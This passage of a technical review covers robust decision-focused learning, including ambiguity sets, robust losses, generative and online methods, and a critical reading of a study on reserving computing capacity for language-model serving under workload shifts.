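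Robust least squares would not have helped the firm either. At the ordinary least-squares slope of 0.03, the squared error is about 1.1 in context A and 3.4 in context B. The worst distribution for squared error therefore contains more of B. Training on it raises the slope, and the firm declines everything at every radius, but the shift that hurts this policy most is towards A. Ren and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in resource allocation, where the worst shifts for average accuracy differed from the worst shifts for decisions. A robust squared-error model is therefore a necessary baseline, but it may protect against a different shift from the one that most harms decisions.

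If the firm's model had an intercept, no mixture of the two contexts could cause regret, so this hedging would be unnecessary.

### A cap on the weights

Another way to limit the worst distribution is to cap how much more common any case can become. If no case can become more than ten times as common, the worst expected regret equals the average regret over the worst 10% of cases. This average is called the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, of regret.

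*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a training method called RESTRO. A strict cap would give most cases no weight, so RESTRO adds an entropy term that makes the weights change smoothly with the loss. Within each small batch of training cases, the method computes the SPO+ losses, derives a weight from each, and multiplies the usual SPO+ subgradients by those weights. After training, the planner still makes one forecast and solves the ordinary decision problem, which takes less computation than solving a robust problem for every decision.

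They report large reductions in tail regret on packing, portfolio, routing and scheduling problems when some options had much heavier tails than others. These gains come from new benchmarks they built, in which minimising average regret and minimising tail regret require different decisions, so the weights can change the decision. The weighting scheme would also work with squared errors.

A decision with low tail regret can still protect poorly against bad outcomes. In one of their examples, route A always takes 30 minutes, while the alternative takes 40 minutes on nine days out of ten and 5 minutes on the tenth, when a fast tunnel is open. Over the worst 10% of cases for each route, route A has a regret of 25 minutes, because it misses the tunnel, and the alternative has a regret of 10. A planner who minimises tail regret therefore takes the alternative, although it is slower on most days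 and averages 36.5 minutes, whereas one who minimises the tail of the travel time takes route A. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) notes more generally that a decision with the lowest worst-case regret can protect less against the worst scenario than a decision based on the forecast alone.

### Outcomes that never occurred in training

A KL set cannot include an outcome with zero probability in training, because the divergence would be infinite. A cap on the weights also excludes such outcomes, so neither method can prepare a model for support shift.

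Wasserstein sets can include new outcomes. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. A set of radius $\rho$ therefore contains small changes to many cases and large changes to a few. To compute the worst case for a decision $w$, we can put a price $\eta$ on each unit of distance. In the form used by *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), and with $L(w,c)$ for the loss of $w$ when the costs are $c$, the worst expected loss is

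$$\inf_{\eta \ge 0}\left\{ \eta\rho + \sum_i p_i \sup_{c}\big[L(w,c) - \eta\, d(c, c_i)\big] \right\}.$$

Each observed cost $c_i$ moves to the point where the extra loss exceeds the transport penalty by the most. This inner search makes Wasserstein sets harder to use than KL sets, which only reweight losses the planner has already computed.

For some losses the search is manageable. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) proves that a finite convex programme gives the worst case if the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions of the uncertain quantities. Regret in a linear problem qualifies. For a fixed decision $w$ it equals

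$$\max_{v \in S}\; c^\top(w - v),$$

where it is enough to check the corners $v$ of the permitted set, and each term is linear in $c$. But this is the worst case for one fixed decision. Training also has to search over models, and the decision still jumps as the forecast changes.

If the costs can take any value, the worst expected regret also has a closed form, the expected regret under the original distribution plus

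$$\rho \max_{v \in S} \lVert w - v\rVert.$$

Bitar (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization*, shows that this extra term pulls the best decision towards the centre of the permitted set as the radius grows. Suppose the firm could accept the same fraction $w$ of every offer. Its worst expected regret would be

$$0.2w + 0.9(1 - w) + \rho\max(w, 1-w).$$

For a radius below 0.7, the firm should accept everything. Above 0.7, it should accept exactly half of each offer, so that it is never far from the best decision.

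A firm that must accept or decline each offer as a whole cannot hedge by accepting part of it. Its worst regret is $0.2 + \rho$ if it accepts everything and $0.9 + \rho$ if it declines everything, so the radius never changes its choice. The radius also has no effect when a planner must pick exactly one of several items, because every item is equally far from the others. A solver with a linear objective normally returns a corner of the feasible set, so a point forecast followed by such a solver may be unable to produce this kind of hedge.

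Minimising the worst expected cost instead of regret would change the firm's decision, but possibly for the worse. Accepting everything has an average cost of $-0.7$ in training and a worst expected cost of $-0.7 + \rho$, while declining always costs nothing. With a radius $\rho$ above 0.7, the firm would turn down every offer and forgo an average gain of 0.7 if the distribution did not shift. Critics of robust optimisation often call such decisions overcautious. A smaller radius would avoid this, but the planner rarely knows how far the distribution will move. A Wasserstein set can also let the inputs move, which would include offers from the new context $x = 3$, but the planner then has to decide which costs are plausible there. Wen and colleagues instead generate plausible shifts with a diffusion model, an approach tested in the language-model serving study.

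### Worst-case regret as a training loss

Yamao, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decision-Focused Learning via Worst-Case Regret Minimization*, build two robust losses for different problems. One protects against errors in the recorded costs. Around each observed cost vector $c$ they place an uncertainty set $U(c)$ of values that the true costs might have had, and they train on the worst regret in that set:

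$$\max_{\tilde c \in U(c)} \ell(\hat c, \tilde c).$$

Suppose the firm recorded a cost of $-0.2$ for an offer, and the record could be wrong by up to 0.5. The true cost is then between $-0.7$ and 0.3, so the worst-case regret is 0.3 for accepting and 0.7 for declining. Ordinary regret would be 0 for accepting and 0.2 for declining. Accepting still has the lower robust loss, but that loss is no longer zero, because the true cost could be positive.

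The other loss protects against a change in the costs at deployment. It places a Wasserstein set around the estimated distribution of costs given the features and trains on the expected regret under the worst distribution in the set. This loss addresses conditional shift because it allows the whole conditional distribution to move, whereas the first loss allows for errors in each record.

Both losses contain a maximum, which Yamao and colleagues differentiate using Danskin's theorem. Under suitable conditions, the theorem lets us find the worst cost vector or distribution, hold it fixed, and differentiate the loss as if that worst case were the actual data. In a linear problem the gradient of regret is still zero, so training also needs a surrogate or a smoothed solver. With SPO+, for instance, the subgradient at a fixed worst-case cost $\tilde c$ would be $2(w^*(\tilde c) - w^*(2\hat c -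 \tilde c))$.

In their experiments, Yamao and colleagues' method achieved lower regret and more stable solutions than existing robust decision-focused methods. This supports their choice of robust loss, but all the methods compared train on decisions. Testing whether the decision loss itself helps would require a comparison with a squared-error model trained against the same uncertainty sets.

Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues made both decision-focused and prediction-focused training robust. Both improved on their portfolio problem, which suggests that robustness mattered more there than the choice between squared error and regret.

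### When the recorded best decision is misleading

A model can also need robustness without a shift, because the costs in a small or noisy training set may differ greatly from the average costs. In *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning*, Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith (2023) call regret measured against the recorded costs "empirical regret". With unlimited data, minimising it also minimises expected regret. But in a small sample, the best decision for the recorded costs, $w^*(c)$, can differ from the best decision for the average costs, $w^*(\mu)$, and many training methods push the model towards $w^*(c)$.

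They show that this favours options whose outcomes vary. Suppose a driver chooses among four roads with the same average travel time. One road always takes that time, while the other three vary independently and symmetrically around it. The fixed road is the fastest only if the other three are all slower than average, which has probability $1/8$. Each variable road is the fastest with probability $7/24$, or about 29%. If a model learns from the fastest road each day, each variable road therefore appears in its training data more than twice as often as the fixed one, although all four are equally good on average.

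Their three robust losses replace the recorded best decision with a less erratic target:

- The robust optimisation loss uses the decision that does best if the recorded costs are wrong in the worst way. Each cost can be off by up to 50%, with a limit on the total error.
- The top-$k$ loss uses the average of the ten best decisions for the recorded costs, so that a close second also counts.
- The nearest-neighbour loss looks up the ten training cases with the most similar features, averages each neighbour's costs with the recorded ones, and uses the regret averaged over the ten results.

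The first two changes affect the approximate gradients of SPO+ and the Fenchel–Young loss, which contain $w^*(c)$, but not the true gradient of regret. The extra solver calls happen once, before training, so they don't lengthen each pass through the data.

The nearest-neighbour loss does not fully correct for skewed costs when combined with the Fenchel–Young loss. In the earlier example, one road takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 60 on the tenth, while the other always takes 22. The steady road correctly has the lower regret averaged over neighbours, but the Fenchel–Young gradient uses only each neighbour's best decision. By direct calculation, averaging the costs raises the steady road's share of the targets from 10% to about 19%, so the model would still learn to prefer the variable road.

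Schutte and colleagues tested the losses with linear models on routes across a 10-by-10 grid, tours of 20 places, and scheduling around electricity prices. For the two artificial problems, they used true costs of degree 6 and repeated each test on 20 datasets. The table gives normalised regret in percent for squared error and for two surrogates, each with its ordinary targets and with the nearest-neighbour loss.

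| Problem, training cases and noise | Squared error | SPO+ | SPO+, neighbours | Fenchel–Young | Fenchel–Young, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route, 100, none | 16.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Route, 100, ±100% | 67.0 | 61.3 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 56.1 |
| Route, 1,000, none | 13.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Route, 1,000, ±100% | 53.2 | 46.3 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 41.9 |
| Tour, 100, none | 22.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
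| Tour, 100, ±100% | 45.5 | 32.5 | 30.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 |

Without noise, most of the improvement over squared error comes from the decision loss. On the route problem with 100 cases, ordinary SPO+ lowers regret by 7.1 points, and using the neighbours lowers it by another 0.9. With heavy noise and 100 cases, the ordinary Fenchel–Young loss does no better than squared error, while the robust version lowers regret by 11 points compared with squared error.

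Across the two artificial problems, the robust losses were significantly better than the ordinary ones in 24 of 36 comparisons with 100 training cases, and never significantly worse. With 1,000 cases, they were significantly better in 13 comparisons and significantly worse in 4, and three of those 4 were on noise-free routes. This pattern is consistent with the losses mainly correcting for noise and scarce data. The scheduling data, 789 days of prices, were too limited to support many conclusions, and only two differences were significant.

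These tests included squared error only in its plain form. A nearest-neighbour version, which fits the model to the neighbours' average costs, would be easy to build. It would probably gain less, because least squares already averages out noise in the recorded costs, but regularised least squares might have narrowed the gap with 100 cases. The training and test data also came from the same process, so the experiments support using these losses to reduce the effect of sampling noise but did not test how they would perform under a shift.

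### Generating the bad cases

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Gen-DFL*, replace the point forecast with a generative model that produces many possible cost vectors for the same features. The method works as follows:

1. Fit an auxiliary model to the data and freeze it. It stands in for the true distribution of costs whenever training has to calculate regret.
2. Draw samples of possible costs from the generative model that is being trained.
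3. Choose the decision with the lowest average cost over the worst share of those samples. The planner sets this share, from the extreme tail up to all outcomes.
4. Update the generative model on a weighted sum of the decision's regret and an ordinary measure of how well the model fits the data.

The fitting term keeps the samples realistic, much as a squared-error term does in a mixed loss. The sampled costs replace an ambiguity set with a fixed shape.

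The main comparison includes squared error, SPO+ and Diff-DRO, a decision-focused method that solves a distributionally robust problem inside the model. The table shows some of the relative regrets in percent.

| Problem | Squared error | SPO+ | Diff-DRO | Gen-DFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, degree 8 | 16.2 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| Knapsack, degree 4 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 15.2 |
| Knapsack, degree 6 | 21.7 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.9 |
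| Route, degree 8 | 45.8 | 81.8 | 39.8 | 13.4 |
| Energy scheduling | 1.91 | 1.56 | 1.49 | 1.09 |
| Hospital beds | 18.5 | 17.9 | 16.4 | 16.9 |

Gen-DFL has by far the lowest regret on the portfolio and route problems. On the knapsack problem, the differences in regret are mostly within the reported variation, and squared error has lower regret than both SPO+ and Diff-DRO at degree 4. Squared error also has much lower regret than SPO+ on the degree-8 route problem. This differs from Lee and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the costs here were much noisier.

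These scores average over all outcomes, so they do not measure protection against bad ones. In linear problems, such as the usual route problem, modelling the whole distribution could help only by improving the estimates of mean costs. A more flexible predictor trained on squared error might do the same. On the two real datasets, Wang and colleagues calculated regret under a fitted model of the costs, which could favour a method that also trains against a fitted model.

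Another of their tests does isolate the decision loss. On the portfolio problem, they trained the same generative model without the regret term, so it only fitted the data. This version had the highest regret at every risk level they tried, and increasing the weight on regret improved the decisions. The architecture and the risk-averse solver stayed the same, so the improvement must come from training on decisions. This is the clearest evidence among these robust methods that a decision loss adds something to robustness, although the test covered only one problem and didn't include a shift.

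### Updating after a shift

Hedging protects against a shift but leads to worse decisions under the expected conditions. A planner who sees the true costs soon after each decision may prefer to update the model instead.

To see how updating affects each method, suppose the second road's cost in the two-road example has risen or fallen by 0.2 in all weather, and the planner has enough new data to retrain both models completely. Both retrained models are still straight lines.

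| Change in the second road's cost | Decision-focused, old model | Retrained | Least squares, old model | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.2 | 0.0052 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.011 |
| Falls by 0.2 | 0.0048 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.014 |

After the rise, retraining on squared error makes the decisions worse, because the old line's error happened to suit the higher cost and the new line's error does not. Retraining on regret finds the right switching point in both cases. Updating therefore restores the advantage decision-focused training had under misspecification.

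But the planner needs enough new data before the next change. In the shop with the slightly wrong model, decision-focused training took about 120 days to overtake maximum likelihood. If demand moves to a new level every two months and the planner discards the old data each time, decision-focused training never catches up.

### Learning one decision at a time

Capitaine and colleagues developed two online methods. In each round $t$, both methods predict the costs with the current parameters $\theta_t$, choose a decision with the ordinary solver, and update the parameters once the planner learns the true average costs.

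The update cannot use the gradient of the decision's cost, which is zero almost everywhere. The methods therefore calculate a smoothed decision for training only. If the task is to choose one of several items, the smoothed decision gives item $i$ the share

$$\tilde w_i = \frac{e^{-\hat c_i/\alpha}}{\sum_k e^{-\hat c_k/\alpha}}.$$

Suppose two items have predicted costs of 0.5 and 0.4 but true costs of 0.2 and 0.6. The solver picks the second item, which is wrong because its true cost is higher. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the smoothed decision gives the first item a share of 27%, and the gradient with respect to its predicted cost is about 0.79, so the update lowers that forecast. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the smoothed decision is almost the same as the solver's, but the gradient is only 0.002. For general linear constraints, an added logarithmic penalty keeps the smoothed decision away from the boundary.

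Smoothing leaves another difficulty, which is that the loss is not convex in $\theta$. A gradient at the current parameters may therefore not point towards better ones. The method called decision-focused online gradient descent handles this in three steps:

1. Search for parameters $\vartheta_t$ that nearly minimise the smoothed cost of the latest round.
2. Pick a random point on the line between $\vartheta_t$ and the current parameters $\theta_t$, and calculate the gradient there.
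3. Take a small step from $\theta_t$ against that gradient.

The random point works because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. If $\tilde f_t$ is the smoothed cost and $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, then

$$\tilde f_t(\theta_t) - \tilde f_t(\vartheta_t) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\nabla \tilde f_t(\vartheta_t + u(\theta_t - \vartheta_t))\big]^\top(\theta_t - \vartheta_t).$$

On average, the gradient therefore accounts for exactly the difference in cost between the current parameters and the better ones. Proofs for convex losses use convexity to get a similar relation, but as an inequality.

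The other method, decision-focused follow-the-perturbed-leader, adds a random term to the objective in each round, then searches for parameters that do well on all past rounds together. It suits a relation that varies around a stable centre. The gradient method uses only the latest round and can follow a lasting change.

### What the online guarantees cover

In online learning, regret usually means how much worse the learner does compared with the best parameters in the model class, rather than with the best decision in hindsight. Static regret compares the learner with the best single set of parameters for all $T$ rounds. Dynamic regret compares it with the best parameters for each round, which is a harder standard.

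For the perturbed-leader method, Capitaine and colleagues prove that average static regret falls roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. For the gradient method, average dynamic regret is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{1 + P_T}{T}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $P_T$ is the total distance that the near-optimal parameters $\vartheta_t$ move over all the rounds. If the environment changes a few times and then settles, $P_T$ stays limited and the bound goes to zero. If the parameters keep moving by a similar amount each round, $P_T$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound does not shrink at all. No method could be expected to track a target that jumps unpredictably every round.

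Both guarantees also include a term for the error of the inner search, which may stay large in a non-convex problem, and require near-ties between decisions to be rare. They hold even if the model is misspecified. However, they are relative only to other parameters of the same model, so they do not imply that decision-focused updating beats updating with squared error.

The dynamic guarantee is probably of little use in the simulation, where the relation changed at random in every round. Both decision-focused methods still clearly outperformed online squared error and online SPO+ when the number of items rose from 5 to 80.

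However, the decision-focused gradient method took ten inner search steps per round, while the squared-error model took one, with a step size tuned by grid search. Giving the squared-error model ten steps per round, or refitting it on recent data, would have made the comparison closer.

The formula for online SPO+ in the paper's appendix differs from Elmachtoub and Grigas's loss. The printed formula's gradient with respect to the forecast is $-w^*(\hat c)$, so each update would raise the predicted cost of the item just chosen, regardless of its actual cost. The formula may be a misprint, but if the simulation used it, we can learn little about SPO+ from the comparison.

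In a further test, Capitaine and colleagues mixed a linear cost function, which their model could represent, with a highly nonlinear one, and varied the proportions over runs of 1,000 rounds. Both methods updated online throughout. Decision-focused updating became competitive with squared error as the nonlinear share grew, so its advantage in the main simulation probably comes more from model misspecification than from following change better.

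## Why did end-to-end training lose on some datasets in a language-model serving study?

The operator of a cloud service that runs large language models has to reserve computing capacity before knowing how much work will arrive. For this problem, Wen and colleagues trained one robust predictor on decisions and another on squared error, and tested both on real workloads that differed from the training data. The one trained on decisions had lower regret on four of seven test sets and slightly higher regret on the other three.

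### Reserving capacity before demand is known

The operator measures workload in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Before each time slot, the operator forecasts the number of tokens and reserves a capacity $a$. If the true workload turns out to be $c$, the net value of the slot is

$$c\,s\!\left(\frac{\min(a,c)}{c}\right) - \gamma\omega\left[P_{\text{act}}\min(a,c) + P_{\text{idle}}(a-c)^+\right], \qquad s(r) = 0.2\ln(20r+1).$$

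The first term is the value of the service. With too little capacity, the operator has to reject the less important requests or shorten answers, so value falls slowly at first and then steeply. The second term is the cost of energy, and idle capacity uses about a third as much energy as busy capacity. The factor $\omega = 1.1$ accounts for the data centre's overheads, and $\gamma = 0.34$ converts energy into the same units as value.

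Wen and colleagues give the energy use of busy capacity as $4 \times 10^{-6}$ kWh per token. If the simulation counted single tokens, serving one would be worth about 400,000 times its energy cost, and the operator could always run at full capacity with almost no loss. The regrets they found are far too high for that, so the simulation presumably uses a larger unit. The examples here assume a unit of 100,000 tokens, which makes the value of serving a unit comparable to its energy cost.

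If 200,000 tokens arrive, reserving exactly enough capacity gives a net value of 0.92. Reserving capacity for 100,000 too few tokens reduces that value by 12%, while reserving for 100,000 too many reduces it by 6%. For very small errors, the reduction is about the same in either direction.

Doubling both the capacity and the workload doubles the net value. The solver therefore reserves a fixed multiple of the forecast, within the machines' limits, and in these examples the multiple is 1. Unlike in the route problems, the decision changes smoothly with the forecast, so regret has a useful gradient. Training on decisions amounts to regression with an asymmetric penalty, as it does for the shop that orders the demand it forecasts.

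### One day of conversations

The data come from two services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, one for conversations and one for programming help. *Splitwise* (2023) describes the first set of records, which cover Saturday, 11 November 2023. In those records, the median coding request had a prompt of 1,500 tokens and an answer of 13, compared with 1,020 and 129 for conversations. The second set, Microsoft's *Azure LLM inference trace 2024*, covers 10 to 19 May 2024.

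Wen and colleagues trained every model on 751 sequences, each covering 28 time slots of conversations from 2023. The test sets contain 798 to 4,320 sequences. If no sequences overlapped, the training sequences and the 2023 conversations in the test data would fill at least 43,000 slots. A day has 86,400 seconds, so either a slot lasts at most about two seconds or the sequences overlap. If they overlap, the training set contains less independent information than its size suggests.

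All the methods use the same predictor, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is a neural network designed for sequences. Its two layers have 128 and 64 units.

### Searching for bad data with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is trained on real sequences to which noise is added in many small steps, here 500, and it learns to reverse each step. It can then start from pure noise and generate new sequences that resemble the real ones. The denoising loss $J(\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ reverses the noise on the training data.

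3D-Learning, as Wen and colleagues call their method, uses this loss to define the ambiguity set. The set contains every distribution $P_\theta$ that the diffusion model can generate with $J(\theta) \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the robustness budget. A known result on diffusion models then gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_0 \,\|\, P_\theta) \le \epsilon + D_{\text{KL}}(P_T \,\|\, \pi) + C,$$

where $P_0$ is the training distribution, $C$ is a constant, and the middle term is small because it compares the fully noised data $P_T$ with the pure noise $\pi$ from which generation starts.

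Ordinary KL sets limit $D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta \| P_0)$ and so exclude support shift, but the reversed divergence used here allows it. Suppose the firm that accepts or declines offers has only seen $x = 1$ and $x = 5$, and a new distribution moves 10% of the probability from each to $x = 3$. The reversed divergence is then only $\ln(1/0.9) \approx 0.105$.

The reversed divergence would be the same if the new offers had $x = 3{,}000$, because it limits how much probability moves to new places but not where it goes. Any realism in the new data has to come from the diffusion model, which has learned the general shape of the sequences. The constant $C$ also means that a budget of 0.03 doesn't correspond to a divergence of 0.03.

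Training alternates between making the data worse and improving the predictor:

1. Generate sequences with the diffusion model and calculate the cost of the predictor's decisions on them.
2. Adjust the diffusion model so that costly sequences become more likely. The method uses proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, and changes only the last 10 of the 500 denoising steps.
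3. Subtract a penalty $\alpha J(\theta)$ from the adversary's objective. Raise $\alpha$ if the denoising loss exceeds the budget, and lower it otherwise.
4. After ten epochs of this search, generate a new dataset and train the predictor on it to reduce the cost of its decisions.

The predictor trains this way for 15 epochs. The whole procedure took 4,900 seconds and 6.8 GB of graphics memory, compared with about 2,100 seconds and less than 35 MB for ordinary decision-focused training. The operator doesn't need the diffusion model after training, whereas Wang and colleagues' generative method draws new samples for every decision.

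### Regret on the seven test sets

In the test set names, V stands for conversations and D for code. The last three columns show results for robust versions of decision-focused training. Regret is normalised, so a regret of 0.683 means the operator obtained about 32% of the best possible net value.

| Test set | Wasserstein distance from training data | Ordinary decision-focused | KL | Wasserstein | 3D-Learning |
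|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23V (Test) | 0.0001 | 0.130 | 0.080 | 0.068 | 0.052 |
| 24D24V | 0.069 | 0.436 | 0.307 | 0.398 | 0.181 |
| 24V | 0.096 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.083 | 0.028 |
| 24D | 0.101 | 0.610 | 0.456 | 0.627 | 0.278 |
| 23D24V | 0.136 | 0.179 | 0.121 | 0.168 | 0.070 |
| 23D | 0.146 | 0.399 | 0.297 | 0.309 | 0.221 |
| 23D24D | 0.157 | 0.683 | 0.507 | 0.689 | 0.314 |
| Average | | 0.363 | 0.261 | 0.335 | 0.164 |

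3D-Learning had the lowest regret on every test set. Wasserstein training did slightly worse than ordinary training on 24D and 23D24D, two of the sets where robustness would have been most useful. When Wen and colleagues added noise to 23D24D, 3D-Learning's regret averaged 47% of ordinary training's, almost the same as the 46% without noise.

Regret depends on more than the Wasserstein distance. The 2024 conversations and the 2024 code are about equally far from the training data, but ordinary training had a regret of 0.100 on the conversations and 0.610 on the code. The type of service seems to matter more. In *DynamoLLM*, Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed a week of records from the same two services and found that the coding workload peaked at 34.6 times its lowest level, compared with 3.3 times for conversations. The single day of conversations used to train the predictor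 probably contained no swings as large as those in the coding workload.

3D-Learning also reduced regret by 60% on 23V (Test), where the data had hardly shifted. Hedging normally makes decisions worse when no shift occurs, as it did for the firm, so the ordinary model probably had too little data or was poorly trained. Simpler ways of adding data support this explanation. Blanking out random values in the training sequences reduced regret on 23V (Test) to 0.097, and adding Gaussian noise reduced it to 0.095. Part of 3D-Learning's advantage therefore probably comes from more varied training data, which would help even without a shift.

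### Four wins and three losses

To test the effect of the training objective, Wen and colleagues replaced the decision objective in 3D-Learning with mean squared error. The decision-focused version performed 6.1% better on average, but slightly worse on 23V (Test), 24V and 23D24D. They show results for individual test sets only in a chart. If the 6.1% refers to average regret, the squared-error version averaged about 0.174, compared with 0.164 for the decision-focused one.

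Changes to the diffusion model had effects of a similar size. Making the network smaller raised average regret by 4% to 5%. Adjusting the last 15 denoising steps instead of the last 10 lowered regret by 5%, and adjusting only the last 5 raised it by 16%.

Wen and colleagues attribute the three losses to robust training optimising for the worst distribution rather than for each distribution separately. This is plausible for 23V (Test) and 24V, where 3D-Learning's regret was lowest, because a model trained for difficult conditions may give up some performance in easy ones.

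The explanation fits 23D24D poorly. If the decision-focused version had given up performance on easy data to protect against the worst case, that protection should have helped on 23D24D, where 3D-Learning had its highest regret. 23D24D may lie outside the ambiguity set, in which case training would not have covered it. But 23D and 24D are also far from the training data, and the decision-focused version won on both.

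The explanation also applies to both versions, since the squared-error version is trained for a worst case too. It can explain why a robust model might lose to an ordinary one on a particular dataset, but not why one robust model loses to another without an account of how their worst cases differ.

### Chance, and an unusual test set

Wen and colleagues don't mention repeated runs or random seeds, and their tables give one number per method and test set, without error bars. A different seed could change the trained predictor, the diffusion model and the generated data. If each test set were a coin toss between the two versions, the decision-focused version would win at least four out of seven half the time. Three of the test sets are merged from the others, so the seven results aren't independent. Wen and colleagues describe the losses as slight, so chance alone could explain them.

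Regret on the merged set 23D24D is also higher than on either of its parts. Ordinary training had a normalised regret of 0.399 on 23D, 0.610 on 24D and 0.683 on 23D24D, and the other five methods in the main comparison, including the two that add noise to the data, show the same pattern. In an ordinary half-and-half mixture of two datasets, normalised regret is a weighted average of the regrets on the two parts, so it has to lie between them. The Wasserstein distance of 23D24D from the training data is also larger than that of either part, which is impossible for an ordinary mixture.

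So 23D24D must contain something that the two separate sets do not. Wen and colleagues say only that they merged the data half-to-half. They might have joined half of a 2023 sequence to half of a 2024 one, which would create sudden jumps in workload that neither year has. They might also have drawn an unusual subset of sequences from each year.

The decision-focused version won on both 23D and 24D, so it would have had to win on 23D24D as well if that set were an ordinary mixture of the same sequences. Its loss there is therefore better explained by how Wen and colleagues constructed the test set, or by noise, than by programming workloads.

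### Easier forecasts and different adversaries

The other two test sets on which end-to-end training lost contain only conversations, like the training data, so the predictor's forecasts were probably most accurate there. When errors are small, shortages and surpluses are about equally harmful in this problem, so training on squared error and training on decisions favour nearly the same forecast. Training on squared error can then work better if it makes more efficient use of limited data, as Elmachtoub and colleagues' theory predicts for a nearly well-specified model. On programming data, errors are larger, so the difference between shortages and surpluses matters more, which favours training on decisions. This explanation accounts for the two conversation sets better than worst-case training does, but nobody has tested it.

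The two versions may also have trained on different generated data. The adversary in 3D-Learning maximises the cost of the decisions, not their regret. Because net value is proportional to workload, the adversary can worsen the result by generating quiet periods. In the earlier example, perfectly served demand of 200,000 tokens has a net value of 0.92. If demand falls to 100,000 tokens and the operator reserves exactly the right capacity, net value falls by 0.46, although regret is zero. If demand stays at 200,000 tokens and the operator reserves half the necessary capacity, net value falls by only 0.11.

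The budget prevents the adversary from moving all the data towards quiet periods, but it may still reduce demand in some cases rather than generate data that exposes bad decisions. In the squared-error version, the adversary appears to maximise squared error, so it would generate sequences that are hard to forecast. If so, the 6.1% gap reflects differences in both the predictor's loss and its training data. Training each predictor on the data generated for the other would separate these two effects. An adversary that maximised regret would also be less likely to move data towards quiet periods unnecessarily.

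### Gradients and the robustness budget

Imperfect gradients are a less convincing explanation. They are a serious problem when decisions change abruptly, but here the reserved capacity changes smoothly with the forecast, and the gradient becomes zero only when the forecast reaches a capacity limit. Wen and colleagues mention estimating gradients from function values alone, which would add noise, but they don't say which method they used in the experiment.

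The predictor in 3D-Learning is an ordinary LSTM, and the generated data stay fixed while it learns. The diffusion model therefore does not create the difficulty it does in *Diffusion-DFL* (2025), which uses a diffusion model as the predictor and has to estimate how its samples affect the decision. The adversary's updates are noisy, but this affects both versions.

The budget could matter more. Average regret was lowest at $\epsilon = 0.03$ and rose with smaller or larger budgets. A smaller budget keeps the generated data too close to the training data to prepare the model for a shift, while a larger one trains the model for conditions that never occur. A single budget may therefore be too large for the conversation sets and too small for 23D24D.

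That could contribute to all three losses, but only if the squared-error version were less sensitive to the budget or worked best at a different value. Wen and colleagues chose 0.03 because it gave the best average result on their validation data, but do not say whether they tuned the squared-error version separately. If they tuned only the decision-focused version, its average advantage of 6.1% may be too high.

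An operator would also have to choose the budget before seeing the shift. In an earlier paper, *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang (2025) found that a budget of 0.015 worked best for forecasting the carbon intensity of electricity. The best value therefore differs between problems, and an operator may not be able to find it using validation data from before the shift.

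### The missing baseline

Wen and colleagues' central comparison is between two robust models. Their tables contain no predictor trained on squared error without robustness, so one of the four combinations is missing:

| Average regret | Squared error | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no figure | 0.363 |
| 3D-Learning | about 0.174, if the 6.1% is in average regret | 0.164 |

On these figures, replacing ordinary decision-focused training with robust squared-error training would achieve about 95% of the reduction in regret from 0.363 to 0.164. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the robust training procedure, including its additional data, not the decision loss.

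Wen and Yang's study includes the missing kind of baseline, though it measures prediction error instead of regret. They trained an LSTM of the same size on 438 sequences from California and tested it on 14 datasets from other years and regions. Ordinary squared-error training had an average error of 0.0450. Further training on samples from an unmodified diffusion model reduced this to 0.0271, and adding the adversarial search reduced it to 0.0163.

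Each step lowered the error by about 40%, although some of the first reduction may come from longer training. Their tables also give a single result per test set, but the differences are much larger than 6%, and these three methods ranked in the same order on all 14 datasets. The language-model study has no version trained on unmodified diffusion samples, so its results don't show how much of the gain comes from the search for bad data.

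The carbon forecasts do not involve a decision, so they cannot supply the result missing from the table. If ordinary squared error also had a regret of about 0.36 on the Azure data, the choice of loss would have made little difference on average, with or without robust training. If its regret were much lower, ordinary decision-focused training would have been the worse choice under these shifts, and part of 3D-Learning's apparent gain would come from comparing it with a weak baseline.

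## How can one tell whether a shift matters for decisions?

In the Azure data, the Wasserstein distance between the training and test sets predicted regret poorly. Ordinary distances between distributions measure how far probability has moved, while regret depends on whether the move changes the best decision and how much worse the old decision now performs than the new best one.

### A long move and a short one

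Suppose two roads have average costs of 10 and 11, so a driver takes the first. The table shows four possible changes in these costs.

| New costs | Distance moved | Best road now | Regret of staying on the first road |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 31) | 20 | first | 0 |
| (20, 22) | 14.9 | first | 0 |
| (10, 7) | 4 | second | 3 |
| (10, 9.9) | 1.1 | second | 0.1 |

The two longest moves stay inside the cone of costs for which the first road is best, so they do no harm. Two other common measures each have the same value for all four moves. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, is always at its maximum of 1, and the KL divergence is always infinite.

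Since regret is at most the diameter of the permitted set times the distance moved, a short move cannot cause a large regret, but a long one may be a false alarm. Liu gives a formula for the stability radius, the distance that a cost vector $c$ can move before its best decision $w_{(j)}$ changes:

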